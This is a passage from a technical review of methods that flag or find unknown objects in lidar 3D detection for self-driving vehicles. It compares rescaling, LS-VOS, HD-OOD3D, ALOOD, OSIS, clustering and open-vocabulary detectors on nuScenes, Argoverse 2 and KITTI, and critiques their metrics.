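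On the nuScenes OOD benchmark, the classifier missed 36.96% of the unknown objects when accepting 95% of the known ones, compared with 44.60% for the maximum softmax probability. Its average precision was 24.68%, compared with 13.74% for the softmax method. Results varied little over five training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points in the share of unknown objects missed. The classifier added about 2 milliseconds to the detector's running time.

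AUROC rose only from 88.87% to 88.96%. The classifier therefore catches more unknown objects than softmax at a strict threshold, where few known objects trigger a warning, but must catch fewer at some looser thresholds. This trade-off suits a vehicle, because a system that flags even one known object in twenty already warns often.

The next table shows what happened when Kösel and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time.

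| Version | Missed unknowns | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 36.96% | 24.68% |
| One scaling factor for all three axes | 38.99% | 20.73% |
| Without the box | 37.97% | 23.88% |
| Without the logits and class | 38.97% | 20.54% |
| Feature vector alone | 39.51% | 20.82% |
| Features from the 2D backbone layers | 39.09% | 19.71% |
| Features from the first 2D layer | 46.40% | 12.29% |
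| Features from the 3D encoder layers | 56.37% | 9.67% |

The choice of layer matters far more than anything else. With features from the first 2D layer or earlier, the trained classifier does worse than softmax, which needs no training. The 3D encoder layers do worst, although work on image detectors had found layers of this type (with batch normalisation and a shortcut connection) to be the most sensitive to unfamiliar input. Adding the box helps little. Adding the logits and class raises average precision by about three points, perhaps because an unknown object's label often fits poorly with the rest of its logits.

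### Density as a shortcut

A rescaled object keeps all its points, so shrunken objects become too dense and enlarged ones too sparse. Seen from behind, the shrunken car in the example has only a fifth of its original area (0.4 × 0.5), so a real object of that size at that distance would return about a fifth as many points. Xu, Li and colleagues (2023) criticised REAL for this in *LiON*, arguing that a network can separate rescaled objects from known ones by density alone, without learning anything about shape.

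The nuScenes result shows that the classifier does not rely on point density alone. Real strollers and trolleys have normal density for their distance, so a classifier that used only density would not flag them. The classifier could still have learned to rely partly on density instead of on something more useful.

Xu and colleagues proposed inserting objects from ShapeNet, a library of 220,000 computer models, and resampling them to match the laser pattern. In their own test on SemanticKITTI, which scores points instead of boxes, the network trained on both inserted and resized objects had an average precision of 43.69%. This fell to 41.82% without the inserted objects and to 29.14% without the resized ones, so the resized objects were more useful despite their faulty point density.

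The test set partly explains this. Its only unknown class was "other-vehicle", and a stretched car resembles an unusual vehicle more than a chair or lamp does. The experiment provides little evidence about ladders or mattresses. A more direct check would be to thin the points on each shrunken object to match the laser grid, as Mosco and colleagues do with their inserted models, and retrain the box classifier. Enlarged objects are harder to correct because they need points that the original scan did not record.

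### Making outliers in feature space

Noise added to the features themselves avoids the laser pattern altogether. Piroli, Dallabetta and colleagues (2023), in *LS-VOS*, applied this approach to PV-RCNN++, a detector that proposes boxes and then refines them. They trained an autoencoder, which is a pair of networks that compress a vector and then rebuild it, on the feature vectors of correctly detected objects. To make an outlier, they compressed such a vector to 128 numbers, added noise and rebuilt it. The noise on each of the 128 numbers is

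o = β × (α + o′),

where o′ is a random value between 0 and 1. With their usual settings of α = 0.25 and β = 1, every number rises by between 0.25 and 1.25. Small noise gives an outlier close to a real object's features and large noise gives one far away, so the network trains on both hard and easy cases. Because the noise is never negative, all the outliers shift towards the same side of the compressed space, and other directions go unexplored.

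An extra output head learns to give these outliers high scores and correct detections low ones. It also trains on the features of the detector's actual false positives. The head trains together with the detector, which changes the detector's weights, so the method is not post-hoc.

LS-VOS is meant to catch boxes drawn where there is no object, such as roadside vegetation detected as a pedestrian. Piroli and colleagues count a box as an outlier if its overlap with the labelled object is below 0.7 for vehicles, or 0.5 for pedestrians and cyclists. A perfect box around a 4.5-metre car therefore becomes an outlier if it moves forward by about 0.8 metres. A box around an unlabelled stroller also counts as an outlier, but nobody scored such boxes separately, so the results do not show whether the method finds unknown objects.

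The method works fairly well for its actual purpose. With the threshold set to accept 95% of correct boxes, it also accepted 26.47% of false boxes on KITTI, compared with 32.34% when using the detector's own confidence. On Waymo data, the share fell from 40.08% to 32.83%. Using plain random vectors as outliers already lowered the KITTI figure to 29.00%, so the autoencoder accounts for about 2.5 points of the improvement. Piroli and colleagues report no version trained on the real false boxes alone, which would have shown whether the artificial outliers are needed.

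On KITTI, retraining raised average precision for pedestrian boxes from 55.75% to 59.80% but lowered it by about 1.3 points each for cars and cyclists. The detector also drew more boxes per scan. Its expected calibration error, the typical gap between predicted confidence and actual accuracy, rose from 0.28 to 0.35. Giving the outlier loss five times the weight cut the share of false boxes accepted to 20.58% but raised the calibration error to 0.41. A planner that uses the confidence values would also need recalibrating.

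### Five substitutes on Argoverse 2

Soum-Fontez and colleagues compared five kinds of unknown object for training, using one frozen CenterPoint detector. Their added classifier, HD-OOD3D, has the same three inputs and halving layers as the one by Kösel and colleagues, but it takes the largest value of each feature over a three-by-three block of cells around the box's centre. It also uses focal loss, which reduces the weight of training examples that the network already classifies well.

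The substitutes were:

- Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, added to the feature vectors of known objects.
- Between 15 and 25 ModelNet objects per scan, drawn from twelve classes such as benches, lamps and wardrobes, with intensities that follow Argoverse 2 statistics.
- PointMixup, which replaces 20% of the objects that have at least five points with a blend of two objects, each contributing between 30% and 70%.
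- Rescaled known objects.
- Top-5 labelling, which takes the five most confident boxes in a scan that overlap no labelled known object and calls them unknown.

The table adds two reference rows: the same classifier trained on true labels for the eleven unknown classes, and the untrained ODIN score.

| Training unknowns | AUROC | Missed unknowns | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 66.5% | 84.5% | 3.7% |
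| ModelNet insertion | 70.6% | 78.7% | 5.0% |
| PointMixup | 72.1% | 72.4% | 7.4% |
| Rescaling | 77.2% | 75.3% | 6.3% |
| Top-5 labelling | 81.9% | 68.2% | 8.8% |
| True labels | 86.8% | 51.1% | 20.0% |
| None (ODIN) | 85.9% | 61.6% | 9.8% |

Top-5 labelling was the best substitute for labelled unknown objects, and Soum-Fontez and colleagues recommend it as the most promising. But ODIN, which needs no training, beat it on all three measures, so none of the substitutes justified training a classifier on this dataset. The paper concludes that added classifiers clearly outperform untrained scores, although its evidence for this comes from classifiers trained with true labels.

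Even the row for true labels should be read with caution, because the classifier was trained on the same eleven classes it was tested on. Holding out some of these classes during training would have better shown how it handles new kinds of object.

Top-5 labelling can only supply examples of unknown objects that appear in the training scans and are boxed by the detector, so a team whose recordings contain no ladders can't get ladder examples from it. Soum-Fontez and colleagues therefore kept the scans with unknown objects for this method and removed them for the other substitutes, which gave top-5 labelling more data, and more relevant data, than the others.

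The validation set averages only about 1.2 objects from the labelled unknown classes per scan. If the training set is similar, nearly four of the five boxes in an average scan fall on unlabelled things such as poles, bushes and bins. The classifier then learns partly to flag ordinary false boxes, much as LS-VOS does. Soum-Fontez and colleagues tried 2, 5, 10 and 20 boxes per scan and found that 5 worked best, but a team can choose the number this way only if it has some labelled unknowns to test on.

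ModelNet insertion may have done badly because of how this version was implemented. The described procedure spreads points over the whole surface of each model and thins them on a regular grid, with no step to reproduce the sensor's laser pattern. The training labels also partly contradict each other, because "cone" is one of the twelve ModelNet classes and construction cones are a known class in Argoverse 2. A better version might improve the results, but this result is a reason not to assume that variety alone is enough.

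### Whether the added classifier harms known objects

When both designs were trained on true labels, the one by Kösel and colleagues did better than HD-OOD3D on most measures. It had a higher AUROC (88.6% against 86.8%), missed fewer unknown objects (43.2% against 51.1%) and had a higher average precision (27.1% against 20.0%). Soum-Fontez and colleagues still prefer HD-OOD3D, their own design, because of its AUPR-S, which is the average precision with known objects as the positives. HD-OOD3D scored 99.7% on this measure, and the other design scored 70.5%. They take AUPR-S to represent performance on known objects, and treat a value below about 99% as a sign that the added classifier hinders the detector.

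The detector is frozen, however, so it draws the same boxes with the same labels whichever classifier runs after it. AUPR-S measures only how well the classifier ranks known boxes against unknown ones. A bad ranking could do harm if the vehicle discarded or relabelled flagged boxes, but at the usual threshold every classifier flags 5% of known objects.

The figure of 70.5% is also too low to be an ordinary area under a precision-recall curve. Boyd, Santos Costa and colleagues (2012), in *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect on Empirical Evaluation*, proved that even the worst possible ranking has a minimum area, which depends only on the share π of positives:

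minimum area = 1 + (1 − π) × ln(1 − π) / π.

In the same HD-OOD3D comparison, the energy score had an average precision of 2.7% with unknowns as the positives. By this formula, unknowns can make up at most 5.3% of the scored boxes. Known objects are then at least 94.7% of them, and applying the formula again gives a lowest possible AUPR-S of about 83%. A classifier would get that score even if it ranked every unknown object as more familiar than every known one. The classifier tested here had an AUROC of 88.6%.

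Other entries point to a problem in the calculation. The detector's own confidence and MaxLogit apparently rank the boxes identically, so their AUPR-S values should match, but they are 99.4% and 98.6%. The software may have evaluated precision and recall only at fixed thresholds, which would make the result depend on the spacing of the scores as well as their order. That would fit the ablation, in which AUPR-S is 99.7% for both versions with focal loss and between 70.4% and 79.1% for the five without it. Focal loss tends to keep scores away from 0 and 1, where widely spaced thresholds can't separate them.

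If AUPR-S is set aside, the evidence for focal loss is weak. Alone, it raised AUROC from 85.2% to 86.8% but lowered average precision from 17.6% to 15.7%. Taking the maximum over neighbouring cells appears to be the more useful change, giving an AUROC of 88.7% and an average precision of 26.5% when added alone. The published ablation does not test this pooling with the inputs of Kösel and colleagues but without focal loss, although that would be the obvious combination to try.

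The AUROC reported for HD-OOD3D itself also differs between tables. It is 86.8% in the comparison with other methods and in the comparison of substitutes, but 88.6% in the ablation, although the other three measures are identical. A ranking has only one AUROC, so one of the two values is probably a copying error. Some of the ablation results are also puzzling, because switching to the 512-number features alone cut AUROC by 8 points and interpolating between cells alone changed it by 0.2, yet the two together raised it by 3.4. The paper gives no spread over repeated runs, so differences of a point or two in its tables may be noise.

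### ALOOD: training on known objects and text

ALOOD (Kösel and colleagues, March 2026) trains only on known objects, without substitutes for unknown ones. It uses the text encoder of CLIP, a model that turns pictures and sentences into vectors so that a picture and its caption have similar vectors. ALOOD uses descriptions of the known classes only, whereas an open-vocabulary detector searches a scene for whatever a text names.

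A small convolutional network adjusts the feature map of the frozen detector. The program takes the vector at the object's centre and mixes in 10% of a scene vector, which holds the largest value of each feature across the map. It then appends 64 numbers computed from the object's box, and a linear layer maps the result to a vector v in CLIP's embedding space.

Each training object also gets a sentence. Half the variety comes from a plain form, "This object is a pedestrian", and half from a longer form that adds the position, dimensions and orientation of the box, with a random choice between the two. CLIP's frozen text encoder turns the sentence into a vector t. Training pulls each v towards the sentences for its own class by minimising

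L = −(1/N) Σ_i (1/|P_i|) Σ_{j in P_i} log [ exp(sim(v_i, t_j)/τ) / Σ_r exp(sim(v_i, t_r)/τ) ].

Here N is the number of objects in the batch, P_i is the set of objects with the same class as object i, sim is cosine similarity, and τ is a learned temperature. The fraction is one matching sentence's share of the total over all sentences in the batch. The loss falls as the sentences for the right class take up more of that total. Every sentence about a car counts as equally correct for every car, so the loss doesn't reward an object for matching the sentence with its own dimensions. The dimensions mostly add variety to the text.

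In use, the program compares v with ten stored vectors, one for the plain sentence of each known class, and computes

s = ‖v‖ × max_k sim(v, t_k).

A low s marks the object as unknown. The length ‖v‖ helps because training involved only known objects, and unknown ones tend to activate the network differently. Without ‖v‖, the scores of known and unknown objects overlapped heavily.

Multiplying the cosine by ‖v‖ cancels the ‖v‖ in its denominator, so s is the largest value of (v · t_k)/‖t_k‖, which is the largest logit of a linear classifier whose weights are fixed CLIP vectors. The layers that process the box are also linear, so each extra metre of length changes a given class's logit by the same amount. The truck logit can therefore fall as a box gets shorter or as it gets longer, but not both, so it can't penalise both boxes that are too short for a truck and boxes that are too long.

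The ablations, all on the voxel detector, show which inputs ALOOD depends on.

| Inputs besides the object's feature vector | Missed unknowns | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.20% | 87.98% | 12.89% |
| Convolutional network | 47.72% | 87.83% | 11.64% |
| Convolutional network, scene | 46.39% | 88.71% | 13.10% |
| Scene, box | 40.18% | 89.09% | 18.22% |
| Convolutional network, box | 37.30% | 90.05% | 20.23% |
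| All three | 37.26% | 90.15% | 21.52% |

Without the box, ALOOD is no better than softmax, so most of its advantage comes from the seven box values that the detector already outputs. This is surprising because the box made little difference to the rescaling method. A classifier trained on distorted objects may already learn to get an object's size from the feature vector, whereas ALOOD has no such examples to learn from.

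It is less certain how much language contributes. Leaving the dimensions out of the sentences raised the missed-unknown rate from 37.26% to 38.56% and lowered average precision from 21.52% to 18.40%. Changing the opening words moved the missed-unknown rate by less than a percentage point. None of the ablations replaces the CLIP vectors with ten arbitrary ones, which would show whether the meaning of the words matters. CLIP presumably places "bus" nearer to "truck" than to "pedestrian", and that may help, but ten well-separated directions may work just as well.

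In another ablation, Kösel and colleagues replaced the single linear layer with a multilayer network that had no activation functions. The missed-unknown rate rose from 37.26% to 42.50%. Stacked linear layers can't represent anything that a single one can't, so the five-point difference must come from how the training went. ALOOD's results don't include the spread over repeated runs, so small differences between it and other methods mean little.

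### The same methods on a second detector

An added classifier is supposed to work with any detector that has a feature map. Kösel and colleagues tested this by running the rescaling method and ALOOD on both the pillar and voxel versions of CenterPoint, using the same nuScenes benchmark. Each cell gives the percentage of unknown objects missed, then AUROC and average precision.

| Method | Voxels | Pillars |
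|---|---|---|
| Detector's own confidence | 63.00 / 85.10 / 7.91 | 70.48 / 85.21 / 10.20 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 44.60 / 88.87 / 13.74 | 45.99 / 90.44 / 19.26 |
| Rescaling | 36.96 / 88.96 / 24.68 | 66.74 / 84.17 / 10.17 |
| ALOOD | 37.26 / 90.15 / 21.52 | 38.78 / 91.18 / 24.66 |

On voxels, rescaling and ALOOD perform about equally well, with rescaling ahead on average precision and ALOOD ahead on AUROC. On pillars, rescaling misses 66.74% of the unknown objects, far more than softmax and only slightly fewer than the detector's own confidence. ALOOD performs about as well on pillars as on voxels. The same group developed both methods, so careless use of another group's code is unlikely to explain rescaling's poor result on pillars.

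The pillar features evidently contain the necessary information, since ALOOD uses the same kind of feature map, so the problem must lie in what the classifier learns from distorted objects. The classifier's settings may suit the voxel detector better. Kösel and colleagues chose mostly small scaling factors because these worked better in experiments, and the choice may also fit the nuScenes benchmark, which consists largely of small objects. Point density could also contribute, because a shrunken object puts many more points into each pillar than a real object of that size would. An experiment on both detectors, with some points removed from the shrunken objects, would test this.

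The Argoverse 2 results were similar, with rescaling doing worse than untrained ODIN. Across three combinations of detector and dataset, rescaling beat the best untrained score once and fell short of it twice. Soum-Fontez and colleagues used their own version of the classifier, so rescaling may not explain all of the shortfall they found. Even so, rescaling's success with one detector is not a reason to expect it to work well with another.

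ALOOD has the better results so far, but it has been tested only twice, both times with variants of CenterPoint on one dataset, whose unknowns are mostly pushable-pullable objects. Kösel and colleagues suggest next trying detectors that refine their boxes in a second stage. A test on Argoverse 2 would be at least as informative, because its unknown classes include large objects such as school buses and articulated buses.

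### When each approach is worth its cost

The rescaling method is easy to try for a team with a voxel CenterPoint and a sparse lidar, because it needs no new labels, trains in five passes through the data and adds about 2 milliseconds. The published settings don't paste extra known objects into training scans, a common form of augmentation, because doing so made the results worse. Before relying on the classifier, the team should compare it with softmax on at least a few hundred real unknown objects, because the training process would not have revealed the failure on pillars.

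ALOOD is the safer choice for another detector, or when no labelled unknowns are available to check the result. Its miss rate for unknown objects was about 7 percentage points lower than that of softmax on both versions of CenterPoint. It also needs more computation than the rescaling classifier, because its two convolutional layers run over the whole map instead of once per box. If those layers keep all 512 channels, they have about 4.7 million weights, compared with roughly 250,000 in the rescaling classifier. CLIP adds no computation at run time because the ten text vectors are computed in advance. Much of ALOOD's gain came from the box, so a team short of computing time could first try flagging boxes with unusual dimensions for their class.

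Labels for rare objects are worth using if they already exist. On Argoverse 2, training with true labels gave an average precision of 20.0%, compared with 8.8% for top-5 labelling. Some of the labelled classes have to stay out of training so that the team can test how the classifier handles new ones. Top-5 labelling is a fallback for a team with many unlabelled recordings of cluttered streets, and it should beat ODIN before anyone deploys it.

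LS-VOS makes sense when the main complaint is that the vehicle brakes for bushes and the team already plans to retrain the detector. Otherwise it is hard to justify, because it changes the detector's weights and the team would have to repeat every test on known objects. Nobody has measured how well it recognises strollers.

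## Finding objects the detector does not box

All the scores described so far can only be computed for objects that the detector boxes, and in the Argoverse 2 tests by Soum-Fontez and colleagues, it boxed only about a quarter of the unknown objects. Researchers have tried to find the rest from the points in the scan by grouping similar points, training a network to recognise objects in general, clustering the points above the ground, and searching for objects by name.

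A wooden pallet lying flat in the lane is a hard case for all of these. A standard European pallet is 1.2 metres long, 0.8 wide and 0.144 high. At 20 metres, with its long side facing a 128-beam sensor mounted at 1.8 metres, it would return about 16 points if its sides were solid. The 32-beam layout used for nuScenes has such wide gaps between beams that more than half of scans would have no point on the pallet. No known class has this shape, so a detector trained on road users will probably not box it.

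### Grouping points by learned similarity

Wong, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying Unknown Instances for Autonomous Driving*, introduced an open-set network called OSIS that labels points instead of relying on boxes:

1. The program merges five sweeps and enters their points in a grid of cells about 16 centimetres on a side.
2. The network computes an embedding φ for every point. This is a vector of F numbers, and training makes it similar for points on the same object.
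3. The network also computes a prototype for each vehicle, pedestrian or motorbike it detects, and one for the road. A prototype consists of a typical embedding μ and a spread σ.
4. Each point gets a score for each prototype, −‖φ − μ‖²/(2σ²) − (F/2) log σ², which is highest when φ is close to μ. The point joins the best-scoring prototype, unless every score is below a learned constant. In that case it becomes unknown.
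5. DBSCAN, a standard algorithm that chains neighbouring points together, groups the unknown points into objects. It measures closeness by a mix of distance in the street and distance between embeddings.

On TOR4D, a private driving dataset, OSIS found 71.3% of 10,127 labelled unknown objects. An object counted as found if a predicted group overlapped its points by more than 0.5. On Rare4D, a private collection of 289 rare objects such as forklifts and horses, it found 66.5%. When the researchers used the true labels to remove all known points, clustering by position alone found 63.9% of the unknown objects, and adding the learned embeddings raised this to 79.6%.

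These figures don't count false alarms. Wong and colleagues left out precision because their annotators had labelled only objects that could be moved separately. In training, the network treated all points outside its four labelled classes as unknown, including those on walls and trees, so it could output many "unknown objects" that don't matter for driving.

The pallet is not as tall as a single grid cell. The program spreads each point over neighbouring cells, which preserves some information about the point's height, but the network still has little to distinguish the pallet from the road.

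### Clustering around doubtful boxes

Cen, Yun and colleagues (2021), in *Open-set 3D Object Detection*, started from the detector's boxes. They noticed that a detector often mistakes one unknown object for several known ones, with high uncertainty about each. In one scene, it boxed a golf cart as two pedestrians and a cyclist. Relabelling those boxes "unknown" would leave three boxes of the wrong size on one vehicle.

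Their network gives each known class a fixed point in feature space. With three classes, the points are (3, 0, 0), (0, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 3). Training pulls each known object towards its own class's point and away from the others, so unfamiliar objects should end up in the middle. The method adds up a box's distances to the three points and treats a small total as a sign of an unknown object. A box exactly at the car point is 0, 4.2 and 4.2 away, while a box at (1, 1, 1) is 2.4 away from each, which gives a smaller total.

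For each such box, the program picks a random lidar point inside it and adds neighbouring points within 4 or 5 metres until it reaches a sharp jump in depth. It then draws a tight box around the cluster. To test for a jump between two points, the program measures the angle at the farther point between the lines to the sensor and to the nearer point. As printed, the rule joins the two points if this angle is below 65 degrees. That would split a flat wall and join a car to the wall behind it, so the inequality is presumably printed the wrong way round.

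Cen and colleagues used the detector SECOND on two datasets: UDI, a private dataset from an industrial park, and KITTI. The unknowns were golf carts and forklifts in UDI, and vans and trucks in KITTI. The table gives average precision in percent.

| Method | Unknown, UDI | Known, UDI | Unknown, KITTI | Known, KITTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary detector | 0 | 78.9 | 0 | 70.5 |
| Low-confidence boxes relabelled | 3.0 | 75.3 | 3.9 | 63.8 |
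| OSIS, adapted to output boxes | 1.1 | 74.1 | 1.1 | 65.9 |
| Cen and colleagues | 13.2 | 79.4 | 9.7 | 66.8 |
| Detector trained on labelled unknowns | 61.7 | 78.4 | 80.6 | 76.6 |

Average precision falls with every false alarm, which helps explain why OSIS looks so much worse here than in its own study. Cen and colleagues found that it marked trees and walls as unknown objects. Their own method did better but is still weak, especially since a box around an unknown object needed an overlap of only 0.1 to count as correct. Two boxes of equal size reach that overlap when they share 18% of their volume.

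The method also leaves the original problem largely unsolved, because it searches only around boxes the detector has drawn. It would miss the pallet unless the detector placed at least one doubtful box on it. If the detector did, the clustering might recover the pallet's outline, because a beam that just misses the pallet's side typically travels almost another metre before it reaches the road.

### Separating objectness from class

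In a detector such as SECOND, a box's confidence is its highest class score, so an unknown object that rightly gets low scores for all the known classes also loses its box. *UOD* (Choi, Um and Jeong, 2024), whose method first appeared under the title *UFO*, adds a separate output for objectness, the likelihood that any object is present. The training target for this output is 1 for every object and 0 for background.

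The network needs examples of objects outside the known classes, so Choi and colleagues took chairs, desks, tables, bookshelves and beds from SUN RGB-D, an indoor dataset recorded with depth cameras, and pasted them into KITTI scans. They resized half of these objects and labelled all of them "anomaly". They also deleted the points of KITTI's unlisted classes from the training scans so that the network would not learn to treat those objects as background.

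They tested on KITTI's "Misc" class, which contains 485 objects within 50 metres, judging by the reported percentages. The next table shows recall at two overlap thresholds and average precision on known classes, averaged over cars, pedestrians and cyclists at moderate difficulty. Each cell gives the value before and after adding their method.

| Detector | Recall at overlap 0.1 | Recall at overlap 0.4 | Known-class precision |
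|---|---|---|---|
| SECOND | 69.7% → 81.7% | 9.3% → 24.1% | 66.6% → 66.2% |
| PointPillars | 76.7% → 82.9% | 18.1% → 26.6% | 63.2% → 62.0% |
| PV-RCNN | 86.0% → 89.5% | 16.5% → 31.1% | 72.6% → 68.6% |
| Part-A2 | 80.2% → 88.9% | 10.3% → 23.1% | 70.8% → 70.9% |

Each detector could output up to 500 boxes per scan, and the evaluation did not penalize extra boxes. Even the unmodified detectors put a box on most Misc objects, but rarely one of the right size. Recall therefore measures what the network can propose, but a vehicle could not act on 500 proposals per scan.

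On SECOND, the objectness output raised recall at an overlap of 0.1 only from 79.0% to 81.7%. Resizing the pasted objects raised it much more, from 72.2% to 81.7%, but Choi and colleagues took the new sizes from boxes in the Misc class. Part of that gain may come from the network having trained on the sizes of the class it was supposed to find without having trained on it.

The separation of known and unknown objects also improved, with AUROC on SECOND rising from 85.5% to 88.5%. This figure includes objects that no box overlaps. The evaluation gives such an object the score of the nearest available box, which may belong to something else. A good AUROC therefore does not prove that the detector found the objects.

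A pallet is much flatter than the objects this network trained on. The shortest of the network's nine anomaly templates is 0.78 metres high. The best-fitting template, 0.8 by 0.6 by 0.87 metres, would have an intersection over union of only 0.14 with the pallet if placed directly over it, so the network would have to reduce the height drastically using only a few points. Choi and colleagues report failures mainly on large or partly hidden objects.

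### Learning objectness from camera images

Pasted furniture represents only a narrow range of objects. In *Towards 3D Objectness Learning in an Open World*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) took their examples from camera images instead. They used Segment Anything, a network that outlines regions in photographs without naming them. They discarded fragments using 3D distances and a second image network, projected the remaining outlines onto the point cloud, and drew 3D boxes around the points inside them. They then trained a detector with a single class, "object", on these boxes and the human labels.

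The finished detector, OP3Det, needs both the point cloud and the camera image when it runs. On SUN RGB-D, with a box counted as correct at an overlap of 0.25, it found 78.8% of objects from classes without training labels, compared with 65.3% for the best ordinary detector. For labelled classes, the figures were 93.1% and 92.7%. A version that took only the point cloud still found 69.2% of objects from the unlabelled classes, so camera images can help in training even if the vehicle has no camera.

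The evidence from driving is much weaker. Liu and colleagues trained a detector on KITTI's cars and tested it on cars, pedestrians and cyclists together. Its average precision was 66.8%, one point above the best alternative. They acknowledge that cars dominate the test, and the result does not show how many pedestrians or cyclists the detector found.

A camera could help with the pallet, since bare wood stands out against asphalt in daylight even when the lidar returns only a line of points. But the detector missed flat items, such as papers on a desk and stickers on a wall, and objects close in colour to their background. It might also miss a dirty pallet at dusk, which is low and close in colour to the asphalt.

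*OW3Det* (Hu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) extended the task to include learning new classes over time. Its detector is meant to label unfamiliar objects, such as a runaway tyre, as unknown, and later learn new classes without forgetting the old ones. Pallets, for example, could become an ordinary class if people or software first found and labelled enough of them.

### How low objects disappear with the ground

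Clustering can find objects without learning what they look like. The program first removes the ground points, which would otherwise connect everything standing on the road, and then groups the remaining points by distance. Ground removal can also delete a low object such as a pallet.

One way to remove the ground is to fit a plane to the road and delete every point close to it. If the fitted plane is tilted by half a degree, it is 0.17 metres too high or too low 20 metres away. A threshold that allows for this error also deletes a pallet 0.144 metres high. A lower threshold would keep the pallet, but would also keep bumps and slopes that could be mistaken for objects.

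Another option is to have a network classify the points before clustering. *ElC-OIS* (2023) describes a clustering method that first removes all points labelled as road, parking area, pavement, other ground, terrain or vegetation. A pallet's height alone does not determine whether its points are removed, but if the network labels them "road", they never reach the clustering step.

Chakravarthy, Ganesina and colleagues tested a method of this kind in *Lidar Panoptic Segmentation in an Open World* (2024). Panoptic segmentation gives every point a class and separates the individual objects. Their network has an extra class, "other", whose training examples come from rare labelled classes. The program clusters all points classified as objects or "other" at six distance thresholds, from 1.25 metres down to 0.32. Each large cluster splits into smaller ones as the threshold decreases, which gives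 a tree of possible objects.

A small network then scores how much each cluster looks like a complete object, and the program chooses the division whose lowest score is highest. Suppose two pedestrians stand 0.75 metres apart. They form one cluster at a distance threshold of 0.81 metres and two at 0.70. If the joint cluster scores 0.3 and the separate ones score 0.8 and 0.7, the program keeps them separate, because their lowest score, 0.7, is higher than 0.3.

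Chakravarthy and colleagues trained on SemanticKITTI and tested on KITTI-360, which has more classes and comes from other districts of the same city. Their method found 45.1% of the unknown objects, while an existing panoptic network with the same base found 2.0%. Lowering that network's objectness threshold raised its recall only to 6.0%. Panoptic quality on known classes was 59.4 for the new method and 56.1 for the existing network. As in the OSIS study, the evaluation did not count false alarms on unknowns.

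Most of the remaining errors seem to come from classifying the points. With perfect point labels on SemanticKITTI, the clustering recovered 97.2% of labelled objects. On KITTI-360, the overlap between predicted and true unknown points was only 11.4%. The network often labelled rubbish bins as pavement, probably because bins usually stand on pavements. It could mislabel a pallet as ground in the same way. When the network labels the pallet "other", clustering should work well, since neighbouring points along its front are only about 0.12 metres apart.

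*Open-Set LiDAR Panoptic Segmentation Guided by Uncertainty-Aware Learning* (Mohan, Hindel and colleagues, 2025) uses estimated uncertainty to find the unknown points, and reports better results than earlier open-set panoptic methods on KITTI-360 and nuScenes. This could recover a pallet for which the network has high uncertainty, but not one that it confidently labels as road.

### Objects found by their motion

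Movement is good evidence that a cluster is a separate object. Chakravarthy and colleagues describe earlier work that clusters each scan, tracks the clusters over time and uses the moving ones as training boxes for a detector, so no annotator has to name the objects.

A pallet on the road does not move, so it would supply no training box to a method that generates boxes from moving objects. A detector trained on those boxes may still find stationary objects that resemble moving ones, such as parked cars, but pallets don't resemble anything that drives or walks. The usual tests don't reveal this gap. For example, *UNION* (2024) trains CenterPoint on automatically generated boxes and evaluates it on eight classes of mobile objects in nuScenes, which do not include debris.

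### Searching by name

An open-vocabulary detector takes class names as text when it runs, so an operator can add "pallet" without retraining it. *OpenAD* (2024) defines open-vocabulary ability as recognising categories that are absent or unlabelled in the training data. The detector computes a vector for each region of the scan and compares it with the vector for each name, much as Kösel and colleagues do in ALOOD for the known classes. The method in *Open 3D World in Autonomous Driving* (2024), for example, combines text features with regions of the bird's-eye-view map.

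Training usually requires camera images because captioned lidar scans are not available in large collections as captioned photographs are. If a camera and a lidar record the same scene, the program can match image regions to lidar points and train the point network to produce vectors similar to those a model such as CLIP computes for the image. After training, the images may be unnecessary. The detector in *Open Vocabulary Point Cloud Object Detection Without 3D Annotation* (2023) uses only points and text when it runs, although its tests were indoors.

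Open-vocabulary detectors find new kinds of objects much less reliably than familiar ones, even when given their names. Liu and colleagues found that one such detector, OV-Uni3DETR, had an average precision of 49.3% on SUN RGB-D classes with training labels and 13.0% on those without. On ScanNet, another indoor dataset, the figures were 31.9% and 15.2%. They also tested recall after replacing every class name with the word "object". OV-Uni3DETR then found 88.8% of the familiar objects and 62.8% of the new ones on SUN RGB-D, both slightly below the best ordinary detector's results.

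Names are still useful for deciding how to respond. *OV-SCAN* (2025) gives the example of telling a fire truck from a school bus, which may call for different driving. But a list covers only what somebody thought to put on it. The detector has a chance of finding the pallet if the list includes "pallet", but if it includes only "cardboard box" and "tyre", the pallet may get one of those names or no box. Longer lists also contain more names with overlapping meanings, which Liu and colleagues cite as another reason these detectors struggle to find everything.

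Tests on real road data are beginning to appear. For its benchmark, *OpenAD* used a multimodal language model to help label unusual objects in 2,000 scenarios from five driving datasets. The survey *Towards Open World Detection* (2025) still describes formal open-world labelling rules for 3D data as underexplored.

### Whether open-set training harms known classes

Soum-Fontez and colleagues say they chose to score existing boxes partly because open-set detectors lose performance on known classes. They cite four works for this claim, but only the study by Cen and colleagues concerns a lidar detector. Two of the others are about objects in images, and the fourth is the original paper on Monte Carlo dropout.

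Cen and colleagues' results only partly support the criticism that detecting unknown objects lowers precision on known classes. Known-class precision fell by 3.7 points on KITTI but rose by 0.5 on UDI. Both figures depend on the threshold for calling a box unknown. A looser threshold would find more unknown objects, but it would also lower known-class precision by labeling more known objects as unknown. The researchers considered only thresholds that reduced known-class precision by no more than 10%, then reported the one with the best balance between known and unknown objects.

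Choi and colleagues describe their losses as minor, which is fair for three of their four detectors. But PV-RCNN's precision on pedestrians fell from 60.6% to 54.5%, a drop few teams would accept. Choi and colleagues attribute the losses mainly to high confidence on unidentified objects outside the known classes.

Poor training boxes can also reduce recall on the labelled classes. When Liu and colleagues added unfiltered boxes from Segment Anything, recall fell from 92.3% to 81.6%. With filtered boxes it was 92.5%. OSIS had the best panoptic quality on known objects in its comparison, 81.5 against 78.8 for the runner-up, but every network compared had an unknown class, so the study doesn't show whether adding that class affects performance on known objects.

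Some designs can therefore avoid this loss. The surest way is to leave the detector unchanged, so that its boxes for known objects stay the same, and run a separate network or clustering program beside it. The vehicle then needs more computing power, and its planner needs a rule for cases where the two disagree. False detections of unknown objects can still make the vehicle brake.

### Whether the unknowns were in the training data

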